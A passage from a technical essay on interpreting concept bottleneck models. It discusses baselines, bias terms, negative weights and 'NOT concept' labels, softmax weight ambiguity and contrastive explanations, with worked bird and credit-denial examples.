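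The observational version did better in their second experiment. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model to predict it and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to pick a few genes out of each correlated group, and the observational version also credits the others, which helped to find genes that the model had missed. This is useful to a biologist, who cares about the disease more than the particular model.

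*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests interventional values for sparse models and observational values for models with highly correlated inputs. Many CBMs have both a sparse head and correlated concepts, so the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to explain what the head calculated, a concept with a weight of zero should get no credit, and the interventional formula guarantees that.

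### Whether to show the bias term

A chart that shows only concepts leaves out the bias term, and how much this matters depends on the baseline. Measured from zero, the three contributions in the cardinal example add up to 17.4, but the class score is 4.4, and the chart doesn't show the bias term of −13 that accounts for the difference. Measured from the training means, the contributions add up to 3.4, which is how far this photograph's class score exceeds the average, so the bias term isn't needed to explain why the photograph scored above average.

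These contributions still don't show the score they are added to. Suppose a skin lesion detector predicts "malignant" above a class score of 0 and gives the average image a score of 3. A lesion with contributions of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2 gets 1.9, so the model predicts "malignant" although every contribution is negative. A chart without the bias term would look like a mistake. Including the term lets the user see that the model classifies even the average image as malignant, which may well be what needs explaining.

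Ranking the bias term among the concepts would be misleading. With a baseline of zero, the cardinal model's bias of −13 is larger in magnitude than any concept's contribution, but most of it only offsets the 12 points that the beak adds to an average photograph. Aas and colleagues describe the corresponding quantity in game theory as a fixed payoff that isn't associated with any player's actions. A chart can treat the bias term the same way by starting at the baseline's class score, 1.0, and adding each contribution in turn to reach 4.4. The label should state the baseline, for example "average training image". In a model with several classes, only the differences between the classes' bias terms affect the prediction, so the size of one bias term means little by itself.

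Percentages show neither the baseline nor the bias term. Changing the baseline from zero to the training means lowers the beak's share of the total contribution from 71% to 12%, with red plumage now at 59% and webbed feet at 29%. The shares add up to 100% with either baseline, but the total is 17.4 with the zero baseline and 3.4 with the training means.

### Reasons for denying credit

American lenders have had to choose baselines for additive credit scores. Under Regulation B, a federal rule on credit applications, a lender that denies credit must give its specific reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to pick the reasons when the denial is based on a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average.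 One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender may use either, or any other method that produces substantially similar results.

If each factor's score is a weight times a value, the shortfall is

$$w_k\,(\bar{c}_k - c_k) ,$$

where $\bar{c}_k$ is the reference group's mean. This is the contribution measured from that mean, with the sign reversed. Both methods therefore rank factors by contribution, and neither uses the weights alone or measures from zero. Here is an invented applicant with 90 points, where the passing mark is 118:

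| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 15 | 42 | 12 |
| Age of accounts | 20 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

The main reason for the denial is card balances under the first method and payment history under the second. Both answers are accurate, and the lender may give either. The first is probably more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, because it compares them with applicants who were only just approved.

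Even among applicants who narrowly passed, the choice of comparison group can change which feature contributes most. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Late payments contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of those who narrowly passed. When the comparison group was instead passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons, though the model consists of decision trees rather than a weighted sum.

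Some researchers use an artificial reference point instead of a group. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the 75th percentile of each predictor, which puts the reference point among the accepted applications. For one declined card application, about 60% of the gap came from the age of the applicant's credit and about 31% from recent credit inquiries. The reference point may not match any real applicant, so the result may be harder to act on than a comparison with people who were approved.

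The rule is stricter about which factors a notice can list. The CFPB requires that the reasons relate only to factors the system actually scored, and that lenders include all the principal ones. An observational Shapley value could violate the first requirement by crediting a factor the system doesn't use. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

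Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use these notices as a case study. They argue that requiring an explanation to reflect a model's behaviour accurately doesn't determine which comparisons to make. That choice has to be justified partly by the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it, because a method's mathematical properties can't justify it alone. They also cite earlier work on how such ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. A lender that picked its reference group after seeing both columns of the table could give whichever reason suited it, and a CBM developer could do the same with a bar chart. Fixing the baseline before looking at individual cases would prevent this.

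## Negative weights and absent concepts

A contribution is the product of a weight and a score's distance from its baseline, and either of these can be negative. In the cardinal photograph, "webbed feet" has a weight of −20 and a score below the training mean, so it adds a point to the "cardinal" score. There are four possible combinations:

| Weight | Score | Contribution | Example for "cardinal" |
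|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above baseline | Positive | The bird looks redder than average, which counts for "cardinal" |
| Positive | Below baseline | Negative | The bird looks less red than average, which counts against it |
| Negative | Above baseline | Negative | The bird seems to have webbed feet, which counts against it |
| Negative | Below baseline | Positive | The bird doesn't seem to have webbed feet, which counts for it |

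The last case is the easiest to misread. The weight of −20 multiplied by the negative concept score for webbed feet gives a contribution of +1.0, which raises this photograph's class score. A user who sees only the weight may think that webbed feet lowered the class score, while one who sees only the contribution may think that the model detected webbed feet and associates them with cardinals. A chart can prevent both mistakes only if it shows the signs of both the weight and the concept score.

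### Scores that cannot fall below zero

In many CBMs, the concept scores can't be negative. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) covers two such cases. A sigmoid function produces probabilities, and some sparse autoencoders, which break another network's internal activity into concepts, replace every negative activation with zero.

When concept scores are never negative and the baseline is zero, a concept's contribution has the same sign as its weight, or is zero if the concept is absent. Suppose a class has a bias term of 3 and a weight of −2 for the yes-or-no concept "webbed feet". A bird with webbed feet gets a class score of 1, and a bird without them gets 3. For the second bird, a chart of contributions shows zero for webbed feet, even though their absence is the reason it scored 3 instead of 1.

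Standardized scores average zero over the training images, so every concept whose score varies at all is above zero on some images and below it on others. If a yes-or-no concept has weight $w$ and is present in a fraction $p$ of the images, its contributions measured from the training mean are

$$w(1-p) \ \text{ when present}, \qquad -wp \ \text{ when absent}.$$

The contributions of a concept's presence and absence always differ by $w$, but their sizes depend on $p$, the fraction of images that contain the concept. With a weight of −2 and a concept present in 10% of images, presence contributes −1.8 and absence contributes +0.2. If the concept is in 90% of images, presence contributes −0.2 and absence contributes +1.8. The absence of a common concept can therefore produce one of the longest bars in a chart, while the bar for the absence of a rare concept is barely visible.

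*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that forces concept scores to be non-negative. Its scores for images were at least four times as sparse as those of several alternatives, by a measure based on the sum of the scores, and accuracy didn't fall. One of the alternatives was the sigmoid function, whose outputs are also never negative, so non-negative scores alone don't make a model sparse. The scores of absent concepts also have to be close to zero.

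### The "NOT concept" label

Oikarinen and colleagues use "NOT concept" to mark a negative weight in their flow diagrams but a negative standardized score in their bar charts for single images. De Santis and colleagues adopted both uses for M-CBM in March 2026.

The two displays can therefore disagree about the same concept:

| Weight | Score | Flow diagram | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above average | "webbed feet" | "webbed feet", positive bar |
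| Positive | Below average | "webbed feet" | "NOT webbed feet", negative bar |
| Negative | Above average | "NOT webbed feet" | "webbed feet", negative bar |
| Negative | Below average | "NOT webbed feet" | "NOT webbed feet", positive bar |

De Santis and colleagues gave a photograph of a melanoma to several CBMs, and a label-free CBM mistook it for a vascular lesion. Its chart includes "NOT dryness or scaling" with a contribution of +1.16 and "NOT Bleeding" with −0.38. Both concepts scored below average, so the weight for dryness must be negative and the weight for bleeding positive. The model treats bleeding as a sign of a vascular lesion, and the low bleeding score counted against that diagnosis. A reader has to work through two negatives to get this from "NOT Bleeding (−0.38)". A flow diagram of the same model would label the two concepts "NOT dryness or scaling" and "Bleeding".

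Different words for the two meanings would help. A chart could say "low bleeding score" for the image and "counts against" for the weight.

### When a below-average score does not mean absence

The label "NOT" is also too strong. When concept scores vary continuously, a negative standardized logit means only that the image scored below average for that concept. Srivastava and colleagues, who use the same label for VLG-CBM, take a negative value to mean that the concept does not appear in the image. That would be right if every score were an accurate 0 or 1, because the mean would lie between the two values.

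In the cardinal model, the concept "has a beak" has a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A photograph that scores 0.29 would be labeled "NOT has a beak", although nearly every photograph of a bird shows a beak. If the scores are spread evenly around the mean, half of the training photographs would get this label.

A raw concept logit of 0 is a natural dividing line between present and absent, since it corresponds to a probability of 50%. Standardization moves this line to the mean logit. If a common concept has a mean logit of 3 (a probability of 95%), an image with a logit of 2 gets a "NOT", even though the concept's predicted probability is 88%. If a rare concept has a mean logit of −4 (2%), an image with a logit of −3 gets no "NOT", even though the predicted probability is only 5%. Developers could avoid these errors by using the raw logit to choose the label and the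 standardized logit to compute the contribution.

The melanoma chart contains an odder case, "NOT Epidermis and dermis layers". These are layers of the skin itself, so it's hard to see how a photograph of skin could lack them. (The contribution was only 0.01.)

Concept scores, especially those from CLIP, can also be high for concepts that aren't visible in the image. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) finds that CLIP's similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are correlated, so "tail" scores high even for photographs that show only a cat's face. It also cites an earlier finding that concepts an image only suggests can score about as high as concepts it shows. In models that use CLIP scores, the sign of a score is therefore weak evidence of absence, wherever the threshold between positive and negative scores is set.

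### How often explanations rely on low scores

Srivastava and colleagues counted how often "NOT" concepts were among the five largest contributions for each of 5,790 photographs in the CUB bird dataset. Of the 28,950 contributions for each model, "NOT" concepts made up 6,687 (23.10%) in the label-free CBM and 162 (0.56%) in VLG-CBM.

Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With the label-free CBM cut to about five weights per class, a "NOT" concept still made the largest contribution in two of the three example photographs. The concept was "NOT a brown and white color scheme" in one and "NOT dark wingtips" in the other.

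I suspect the main reason is that the two models learn their concepts differently. The label-free CBM learns to imitate CLIP's similarities, which vary continuously across all images. VLG-CBM learns from the labels of an object detector, which checks each photograph only for concepts that a language model proposed for that species. Most concepts are therefore labelled present in only a few species, and the absence of a rare concept contributes little. If a concept is present in 1% of images and the scores match the labels, its absence contributes 1% of the weight and its presence 99%.

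An experiment by De Santis and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a version of VLG-CBM in which the detector looked for every concept in every photograph. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a grey, black and white songbird, four of the five largest contributions then came from "NOT" concepts:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NOT red shoulders | +1.80 |
| NOT stocky body | +1.35 |
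| NOT large black spider | +0.88 |
| NOT small blue green body | +0.77 |
| Long black and white tail | +0.60 |

This is only one photograph, but the same researchers also found a more serious problem with the original procedure. They replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the model was still about as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. If the detector looks for a concept only in photographs of one species, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species, whatever the concept's name. A model with such concepts can classify images with little negative evidence. The figure of 0.56% may therefore partly result from information leakage, and it isn't good evidence that VLG-CBM's explanations are better.

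A concept labeled "NOT" can make a positive contribution, as "NOT dark wingtips" did (+2.07) in the full label-free CBM. Srivastava and colleagues show examples with negative contributions for LM4CV but not for the label-free CBM or VLG-CBM. They hypothesize that LM4CV's negative contributions come from its dense head, which includes irrelevant concepts. A sparse head keeps only relevant concepts, so they expect most of its contributions to be positive.

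This is plausible, but the three models differ in more than the density of their heads. Sparse heads can also produce negative contributions, as with "NOT Bleeding" and with several concepts when Schrodi's model mistook an electric ray for a stingray. These charts also show contributions to the predicted class, which has the highest score, so the contributions will tend to be positive in any model.

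### Whether absence is a good reason

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cite missing concepts. Srivastava and colleagues call the label-free CBM's negative concepts "less informative" and think explanations like VLG-CBM's are closer to human perception. Their view is understandable, because any photograph lacks countless things, and the absence of a large black spider barely helps identify the bird in the picture.

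The absence of a concept is more informative when the concept is common. Suppose 20 of 200 species have a red crest. Seeing a red crest leaves 20 candidates, while seeing no red crest leaves 180. If 180 species had a red crest, the numbers would be reversed, and its absence would be the better clue. Absence can also be decisive when only two candidates are left and one of them always has the crest. Absence is therefore less informative than presence for most rare concepts, but not in general.

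On the other side of the dispute, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that the absence of a specific symptom may matter more to a diagnosis than dozens of normal bodily functions. They also describe a model of motion detection in fruit flies, in which a neuron responds to rightward motion only when there is no leftward motion. This helps the fly tell something moving sideways from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once.

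They define absence in terms of an intervention. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept would lower the neuron's activation:

$$f(x, C=1) < f(x, C=0) ,$$

where $x$ is the rest of the input and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A network can do this with a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept, plus some other source of activation. A linear head with a negative weight has the same structure, with the bias term and the other concepts supplying the rest of the score. In a CBM, users can therefore find encoded absences by looking for negative weights, although some of these may arise only because concepts are correlated.

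In an ordinary network, finding them takes experiments. Hesse and colleagues studied channels, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image, in the last layer before the classifier. For each channel they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one that activated the channel as little as possible. The average activations were as follows:

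| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the first two networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches removed little. The effect was weaker in the third network. Some drop was expected because the researchers chose these patches for their low activation, but it was much larger than a random patch could cause.

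They then looked at what suppressed individual channels. Several channels that were important for one dog breed responded to that breed's features and were suppressed by those of a similar breed. For example, Leonberger features suppressed a channel that was important for Border Collies. They show only three examples, but these fit the point about having few candidates, since the absence of a feature should help most in telling similar breeds apart.

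I think their experiment with skin lesions is the best argument for showing absences. They built a training set in which every photograph of a benign lesion contained a colourful patch and no photograph of a malignant lesion did. A standard method for removing such a bias trains the model to ignore the patch when it predicts "benign". This seemed to work, with an average accuracy of 77% on photographs without patches. But when the patches were on the malignant lesions instead, the model classified only 17% of these lesions correctly, because a missing patch still counted as evidence of malignancy. Also training it to ignore the patch for the "malignant" output raised this to 43%, and raised the average accuracy without patches to 81%, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data.

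A missing sticker is a bad reason to diagnose cancer, so someone checking the model needs to know if it relied on one being absent. If a CBM had learned this shortcut, "NOT colourful patch" might be the most useful line in its explanation. An explanation should include a concept's absence if the model used it, whether or not that absence is a good reason for the prediction.

### Heads without negative weights

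Some CBMs avoid negative weights. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which applies softmax to its table of weights, making every weight positive. The paper describes a weight as the affinity between a concept and a class. Positive weights are easier to read because a higher concept score can never lower a class score, and only the first two of the four cases remain.

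LaBo's results suggest that requiring positive weights doesn't reduce accuracy much. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo classified 63.4% of images correctly after training on one image per class, against 51.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With all the training data, LaBo scored 85.7% against 87.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of positive weights, because LaBo also starts from weights that favour the concepts a language model proposed for each class, which helps most when there is little data.

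A concept can also have a positive weight for a class and still be evidence against it. Suppose webbed feet have a weight of −20 for "cardinal" and 20 for "duck", the only other class. Adding 25 to both gives weights of 5 and 45. Both class scores rise by the same amount on any image, so the probabilities don't change. But webbed feet now appear in the list for "cardinal" as evidence for a cardinal, and readers can only tell that they count against it by comparing the list with the one for "duck".

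When Srivastava and colleagues gave LaBo's concepts a sparse head that allowed negative weights, "NOT" concepts appeared among its top five. In one explanation, "NOT sometimes called the 'sea sparrow' due to its black and white plumage" contributed the most. The original LaBo uses a softmax, which never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every class depends at least slightly on every concept.

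A more recent design has weights that are both non-negative and sparse. Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, use a second network to generate a raw weight $u_k$ for each concept from the concept's text. A function called sparsemax then subtracts a threshold $\xi$ from all of a class's raw weights and sets any negative result to zero:

$$w_k = \max(u_k - \xi,\, 0), \qquad \sum_k w_k = \tau .$$

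The threshold is chosen so that the remaining weights add up to $\tau$, which the model learns. Du and colleagues compared their model with a label-free CBM on five datasets and two image networks, with about 30 nonzero weights per class. Their model was more accurate in nine of the ten comparisons. With one of the networks, for example, it classified 63.5% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 56.9% for the label-free CBM. Here too the models differ in other ways, but the results don't suggest that non-negative weights reduce accuracy.

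In a sparse head, barring negative weights changes how the model can express negative evidence. Adding 25 to a concept's weight for every class would make all the zero weights nonzero, so they would no longer be sparse. For webbed feet to count against "cardinal", a sparse head without negative weights has to give them a positive weight for each class of web-footed bird. If negative weights are allowed, one negative weight for "cardinal" could be enough.

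Kazmierczak and colleagues go further and use weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. They also rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest and highest in training become 0 and 1. Their model uses the smaller and the larger of two concepts' scores as well as the individual scores, so it isn't a plain weighted sum, but raising a concept's score can never lower the output. They argue that this makes the effect of removing a concept unambiguous. In a head with mixed signs, setting a concept's weights to zero might remove evidence for one class and evidence against another.

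The normalization limits every class score to between 0 and 1, which keeps softmax probabilities low when there are many classes. If one of 200 classes scored 1 and the others scored 0, softmax would give the top class a probability of only 1.3%. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore divide the class scores by 0.005 before applying softmax. Their model ranked first or second in accuracy on all four of their main datasets, but they limited every method to an internal layer of eight units, and every method did poorly on CUB.

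None of these restrictions would prevent the shortcut in the skin lesion experiment. A CBM with only positive weights could give "colourful patch" a large weight for "benign" and zero weight for "malignant". A lesion without a patch would then be more likely to be classified as malignant, but the patch would not appear in the explanation of the "malignant" score.

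## Comparing weights between classes

Adding 25 to the webbed-feet weights for both "cardinal" and "duck" left the probabilities unchanged. In a softmax model with any number of classes, adding the same number to a concept's weights for all classes has the same result. Only the differences between classes' weights affect the predictions, so the predictions don't determine the sign or size of any one class's weight.

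### Adding the same number to every class

Suppose someone adds a number $d_k$ to the weight of concept $k$ in every class. Each class score becomes

$$s'_r = \sum_k (w_{r,k} + d_k)\,c_k + b_r = s_r + D, \qquad D = \sum_k d_k\,c_k .$$

The amount $D$ changes from image to image, but on any one image it is the same for every class. Softmax therefore gives

$$p'_r = \frac{e^{s_r + D}}{\sum_q e^{s_q + D}} = \frac{e^{D}\,e^{s_r}}{e^{D}\sum_q e^{s_q}} = p_r .$$

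The same argument covers a number added to every class's bias term.

To see the effect, give the cardinal model a rival class, "summer tanager", another red songbird. Its weights are 25 for red plumage, 10 for a beak and −30 for webbed feet, and its bias term is −3. The photograph that scores 4.4 for "cardinal" scores

$$25 \times 0.28 + 10 \times 0.31 + (-30) \times 0.10 - 3 = 4.1$$

for "summer tanager". If these are the only two classes, softmax gives the cardinal 57%. Now subtract 25 from the red-plumage weight in both classes. Both weights become 0, both class scores fall by 7.0, and the cardinal still gets 57%. Subtracting 30 makes both weights −5, again with the same predictions. Red plumage can thus look like a strong reason for "cardinal", no reason at all or a reason against it.

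Rescaling a concept's scores can't change the sign of its weight, and moving the baseline can't change the weight. Adding the same number to every class's weight for a concept can change the sign and size of a weight and the concept's contribution, but not the difference between two classes' weights. In this example, that difference is 0 for red plumage, 30 for the beak and 10 for webbed feet.

*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result for models that replace each product of weight and score with a curve. It plots six toy models, each with three classes and one feature, that all make identical predictions. All three curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third. In one plot, the scores of classes A and B both rise, although only A's probability rises.

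For a linear head, the slope of a class's probability shows how this happens:

$$\frac{\partial p_r}{\partial c_k} = p_r\Bigl(w_{r,k} - \sum_q p_q\,w_{q,k}\Bigr) .$$

A higher concept score makes class $r$ more probable only if the class's weight for that concept is above the average over all classes, with each class counted according to its probability. For webbed feet, that average is about −24 on this photograph. The cardinal's weight of −20 is higher, so a slightly higher webbed-feet score would make "cardinal" more probable. The cardinal's class score would fall, but the tanager's would fall by more.

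### How penalties choose one version

The predictions don't depend on which version of the weights a model has, but a penalty on the weights does. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, work out which version the elastic net prefers. For each concept separately, the best number $t$ to subtract from every class's weight is the one that minimizes

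$$\sum_r \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)(w_{r,k}-t)^2 + \alpha\,|w_{r,k}-t|\right] .$$

With only the squared (L2) penalty, $t$ is the mean, so after training a concept's weights average zero over the classes. With only the absolute-value (L1) penalty, $t$ is a median, so zero is a median of the trained weights. With the elastic net, $t$ lies between the mean and the median. Friedman and colleagues don't penalize the bias terms, so they subtract their mean from them.

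Suppose a red crest is evidence for one of 200 species and doesn't help tell the others apart. If the crest's weight for that species must be 5 higher than for the rest, L1 sets it to 5 and leaves the other 199 weights at zero. L2 sets it to 4.975 and the others to −0.025 each. The predictions are identical, but under L2 the crest appears as slight evidence against 199 species.

Racket's *Multinomial classification (K classes)*, a software manual page, gives a small example with three clusters of points, one of which differs from the others in its second coordinate. The fitted weights for that coordinate are 0, 0 and 2.02. Weights of −0.67, −0.67 and 1.35 would give the same predictions with a smaller L2 penalty.

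The sparse heads in label-free CBMs use $\alpha = 0.99$, which makes the penalty nearly pure L1. If most classes have a weight of zero for a concept, a positive weight means that the concept favours a class over a typical one. This is a useful way to read a sparse head, but it relies on zero weights that result from the penalty. A class with a zero weight can still lose probability to another class when the concept's score rises.

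Without any penalty, the training loss is the same for every version. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to a concept's weights sum to zero across the classes, so their mean stays at its random starting value.

Another option is to choose a reference class and subtract its weights from every other class's. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* (Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and also cites a penalty on the differences between classes' weights. Those differences are what matter for the predictions, but the penalty alone doesn't select one of the equivalent sets of weights, because adding the same number to every class's weight for a concept leaves the penalty unchanged.

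Choosing a reference class makes the weights unique, but readers may still misunderstand them. Zhang and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on all live births in the United States in 2011, with one class for surviving infants and eleven for causes of death. With survival as the reference class, the curves for all eleven causes fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found such plots misleading and asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. Zhang and colleagues then shifted the curves so that each rose where its class's probability rose on average. The new curves showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die in accidents, and that deaths from congenital malformations peaked at a birthweight of 1,500 grams.

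The original curves correctly compared each cause of death with survival, but the expert was looking for the probability of each cause. The method also works for a softmax model with a linear head, where it centres each concept's weights on their mean unless that would give a class a slope in the wrong direction.

### Two classes, and a separate output for each class

A model with only two classes needs only one set of weights. In the usual form, which Friedman and colleagues also describe,

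$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = b + \sum_k w_k\,c_k ,$$

so a positive weight always makes class 1 more probable. Some two-class CBMs have a set of weights for each class instead. With softmax, they make the same predictions as a model with the single set $w_k = w_{1,k} - w_{2,k}$.

In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sort molecules into two classes using chemical substructures as concepts. They call four concepts critical because their weights are high for both classes in a flow diagram, where line width depends on the weight's absolute value. If softmax follows the head, weights of 0.4 and −0.4 for the two classes have a strong effect on the prediction, while weights of 0.4 and 0.4 cancel out. The diagram would show both pairs with equally wide lines.

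For another version of the model, Niu and colleagues list the weights of two of these concepts:

| Concept | Class 0 | Class 1 | Sum of absolute weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (purine ring) | 0.384 | −0.011 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| 42 (pteridine ring) | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.282 | 0.094 |

The purine ring is 1.4 times as important as the pteridine ring per unit of score when measured by the sum of absolute weights, and 4.2 times as important when measured by the difference between the weights. The weights for the pteridine ring also suggest that training doesn't always find the version with the lowest penalty. Niu and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which would have been lower with weights of 0.094 and 0.

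Other models apply the sigmoid function to each class score, which gives each class a separate probability. This suits images that can belong to several classes at once. Such a model would give the photograph a 98.8% chance of showing a cardinal and a 98.4% chance of showing a summer tanager. Subtracting 25 from both red-plumage weights would reduce these to about 7% and 5%. The sign of a weight has a definite meaning in these models, because a positive weight always makes its class more probable. But if a user picks the class with the highest probability, the choice again depends on the differences between weights.

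### Contributions to the choice between two classes

People often want to know why a model predicted one class and not a particular alternative. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) phrases this question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the actual outcome and Q, the foil, is the alternative that someone expected. It cites Peter Lipton's argument that answering such a question is often easier than giving a complete explanation.

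With a linear head, the answer is a subtraction. The contrastive contribution of concept $k$ to the choice of class $a$ over class $b$ is

$$(w_{a,k} - w_{b,k})\,(c_k - \beta_k) ,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the baseline. These contributions, plus the difference between the two classes' scores at the baseline, add up to $s_a - s_b$. Under softmax this equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$, so the sum explains the ratio of the two probabilities exactly. Adding the same number to a concept's weight in every class doesn't affect it.

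Here are the contributions for the photograph, measured from the training means:

| Term | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Has a beak | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Webbed feet | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bias term at the means | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class score | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

Red plumage contributes most to the cardinal's score but does not affect the choice between the two birds. The low webbed-feet score supports both species, but it supports the tanager more. Together the concepts favour the tanager by 0.2, and the model predicts the cardinal only because it scores the cardinal 0.5 higher than the tanager on an average image.

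That last conclusion depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the beak contributes 9.3 and webbed feet contribute 1.0 in favour of the cardinal, while the bias terms favour the tanager by 10. Red plumage contributes 0 with any baseline because its two weights are equal.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses "contrastive" in another sense. There, a contrastive explanation is a set of concepts that would change the prediction if changed, with no unnecessary concepts in the set. With only these two classes, a large enough change to either the beak score or the webbed-feet score would change the prediction by itself, while red plumage could never appear in such an explanation.

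### What a chart of the predicted class leaves out

The charts of single predictions in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper and Schrodi and colleagues' paper show contributions to the predicted class only. When Schrodi and colleagues' model misclassified an electric ray as a stingray, blue and green dots contributed the most to the "stingray" score. The chart can't show whether the dots caused the mistake, because they might have added just as much to the "electric ray" score.

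A concept can also determine which of two classes the model predicts without appearing in the chart. If its weight is zero for the predicted class and negative for the rival, it can lower the rival's score enough to change the prediction. Similarly, in the skin lesion example, the absence of the colourful patch would have a positive contrastive contribution to "malignant" over "benign" when measured from the training mean.

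Sparse heads reduce the problem for classes that have little in common. If a concept has zero weight for the rival class, it adds as much to the gap between the two classes' scores as it does to the predicted class's score. In the ImageNet model, each class uses about 35 of 4,505 concepts, so two classes would share fewer than one on average if their concepts were chosen at random. But similar classes share more, as "orange" and "lemon" do in Oikarinen and colleagues' flow diagram. A chart of only one class is therefore most likely to mislead when the model has confused two similar classes, which is when people most need an explanation.

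The same problem can occur with heatmaps of important pixels. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind Furby and colleagues' percentages, to an image of a zebra and an elephant. The method produced the same heatmap for both classes, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for the class "zebra".

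Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, extract ten concepts per class from the last layer before the classifier of an ordinary image network. They then divide the difference between two class scores among these concepts, using a baseline of zero. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, one of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less for this choice. Several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled out. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

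Visser and colleagues also split each contrastive contribution into its effects on the two class scores, to separate evidence that the classes share from evidence that affects only one. Adding the same number to a concept's weight in both classes changes this split and can turn one-sided evidence into shared evidence, even though the total contribution and every prediction stay the same.

Visser and colleagues then removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the class scores more than removing random concepts did. Removing the top-ranked concepts that favoured the foil also had clearly more effect than removing concepts that were important for the predicted class in general. These results support the method, although a ranking designed around the score difference should do well on such a test. The concepts only approximate the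 network's internal activity, so Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the contributions more than their exact sizes.

### Which rival to compare with

A user with a specific alternative in mind can choose the rival. Otherwise the software has to, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compare three ways of doing it, following a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang:

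- The mean contrast subtracts the average explanation of all the other classes.
- The max contrast subtracts the explanation of the highest-scoring rival.
- The weighted contrast subtracts an average over all rivals, with each one counted in proportion to its probability.

The mean contrast is the least useful for a linear head. If a concept's weights average zero over the classes, as they do under an L2 penalty, subtracting the average of the other classes' weights from each weight multiplies them all by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Eriksson and colleagues found that mean-contrast heatmaps looked almost the same as ordinary ones. Altering pixels according to the ordinary explanation or the mean contrast raised the class score, while using the max or weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy instead.

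They also tested the weighted contrast on bird photographs where the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 10%. They blurred everything except the regions that a heatmap marked as favouring one species, then measured that species' share of the top two species' combined probability. For the second species, the average share rose from 29% to 46% with ordinary GradCAM heatmaps and to 76% with weighted ones. For the top species, it rose from 71% to 75% with ordinary heatmaps and to 86% with weighted ones. These heatmaps mark pixels rather than concepts, but the comparison between class scores is the same.

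The weighted contrast is better when several rivals are close, because its contributions follow the slope of the predicted class's probability. The max contrast covers only one rival, but its contributions and baseline difference add up exactly to the logarithm of a probability ratio. For the cardinal photograph, the two contrasts are identical because the tanager is the only rival.

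## When different weights give the same predictions

Comparing two classes' weights removes the ambiguity that softmax creates, but overlapping concepts create another. If two concepts carry the same information, a class's weights on them can change without affecting its score on any photograph.

### Two concepts with equal scores

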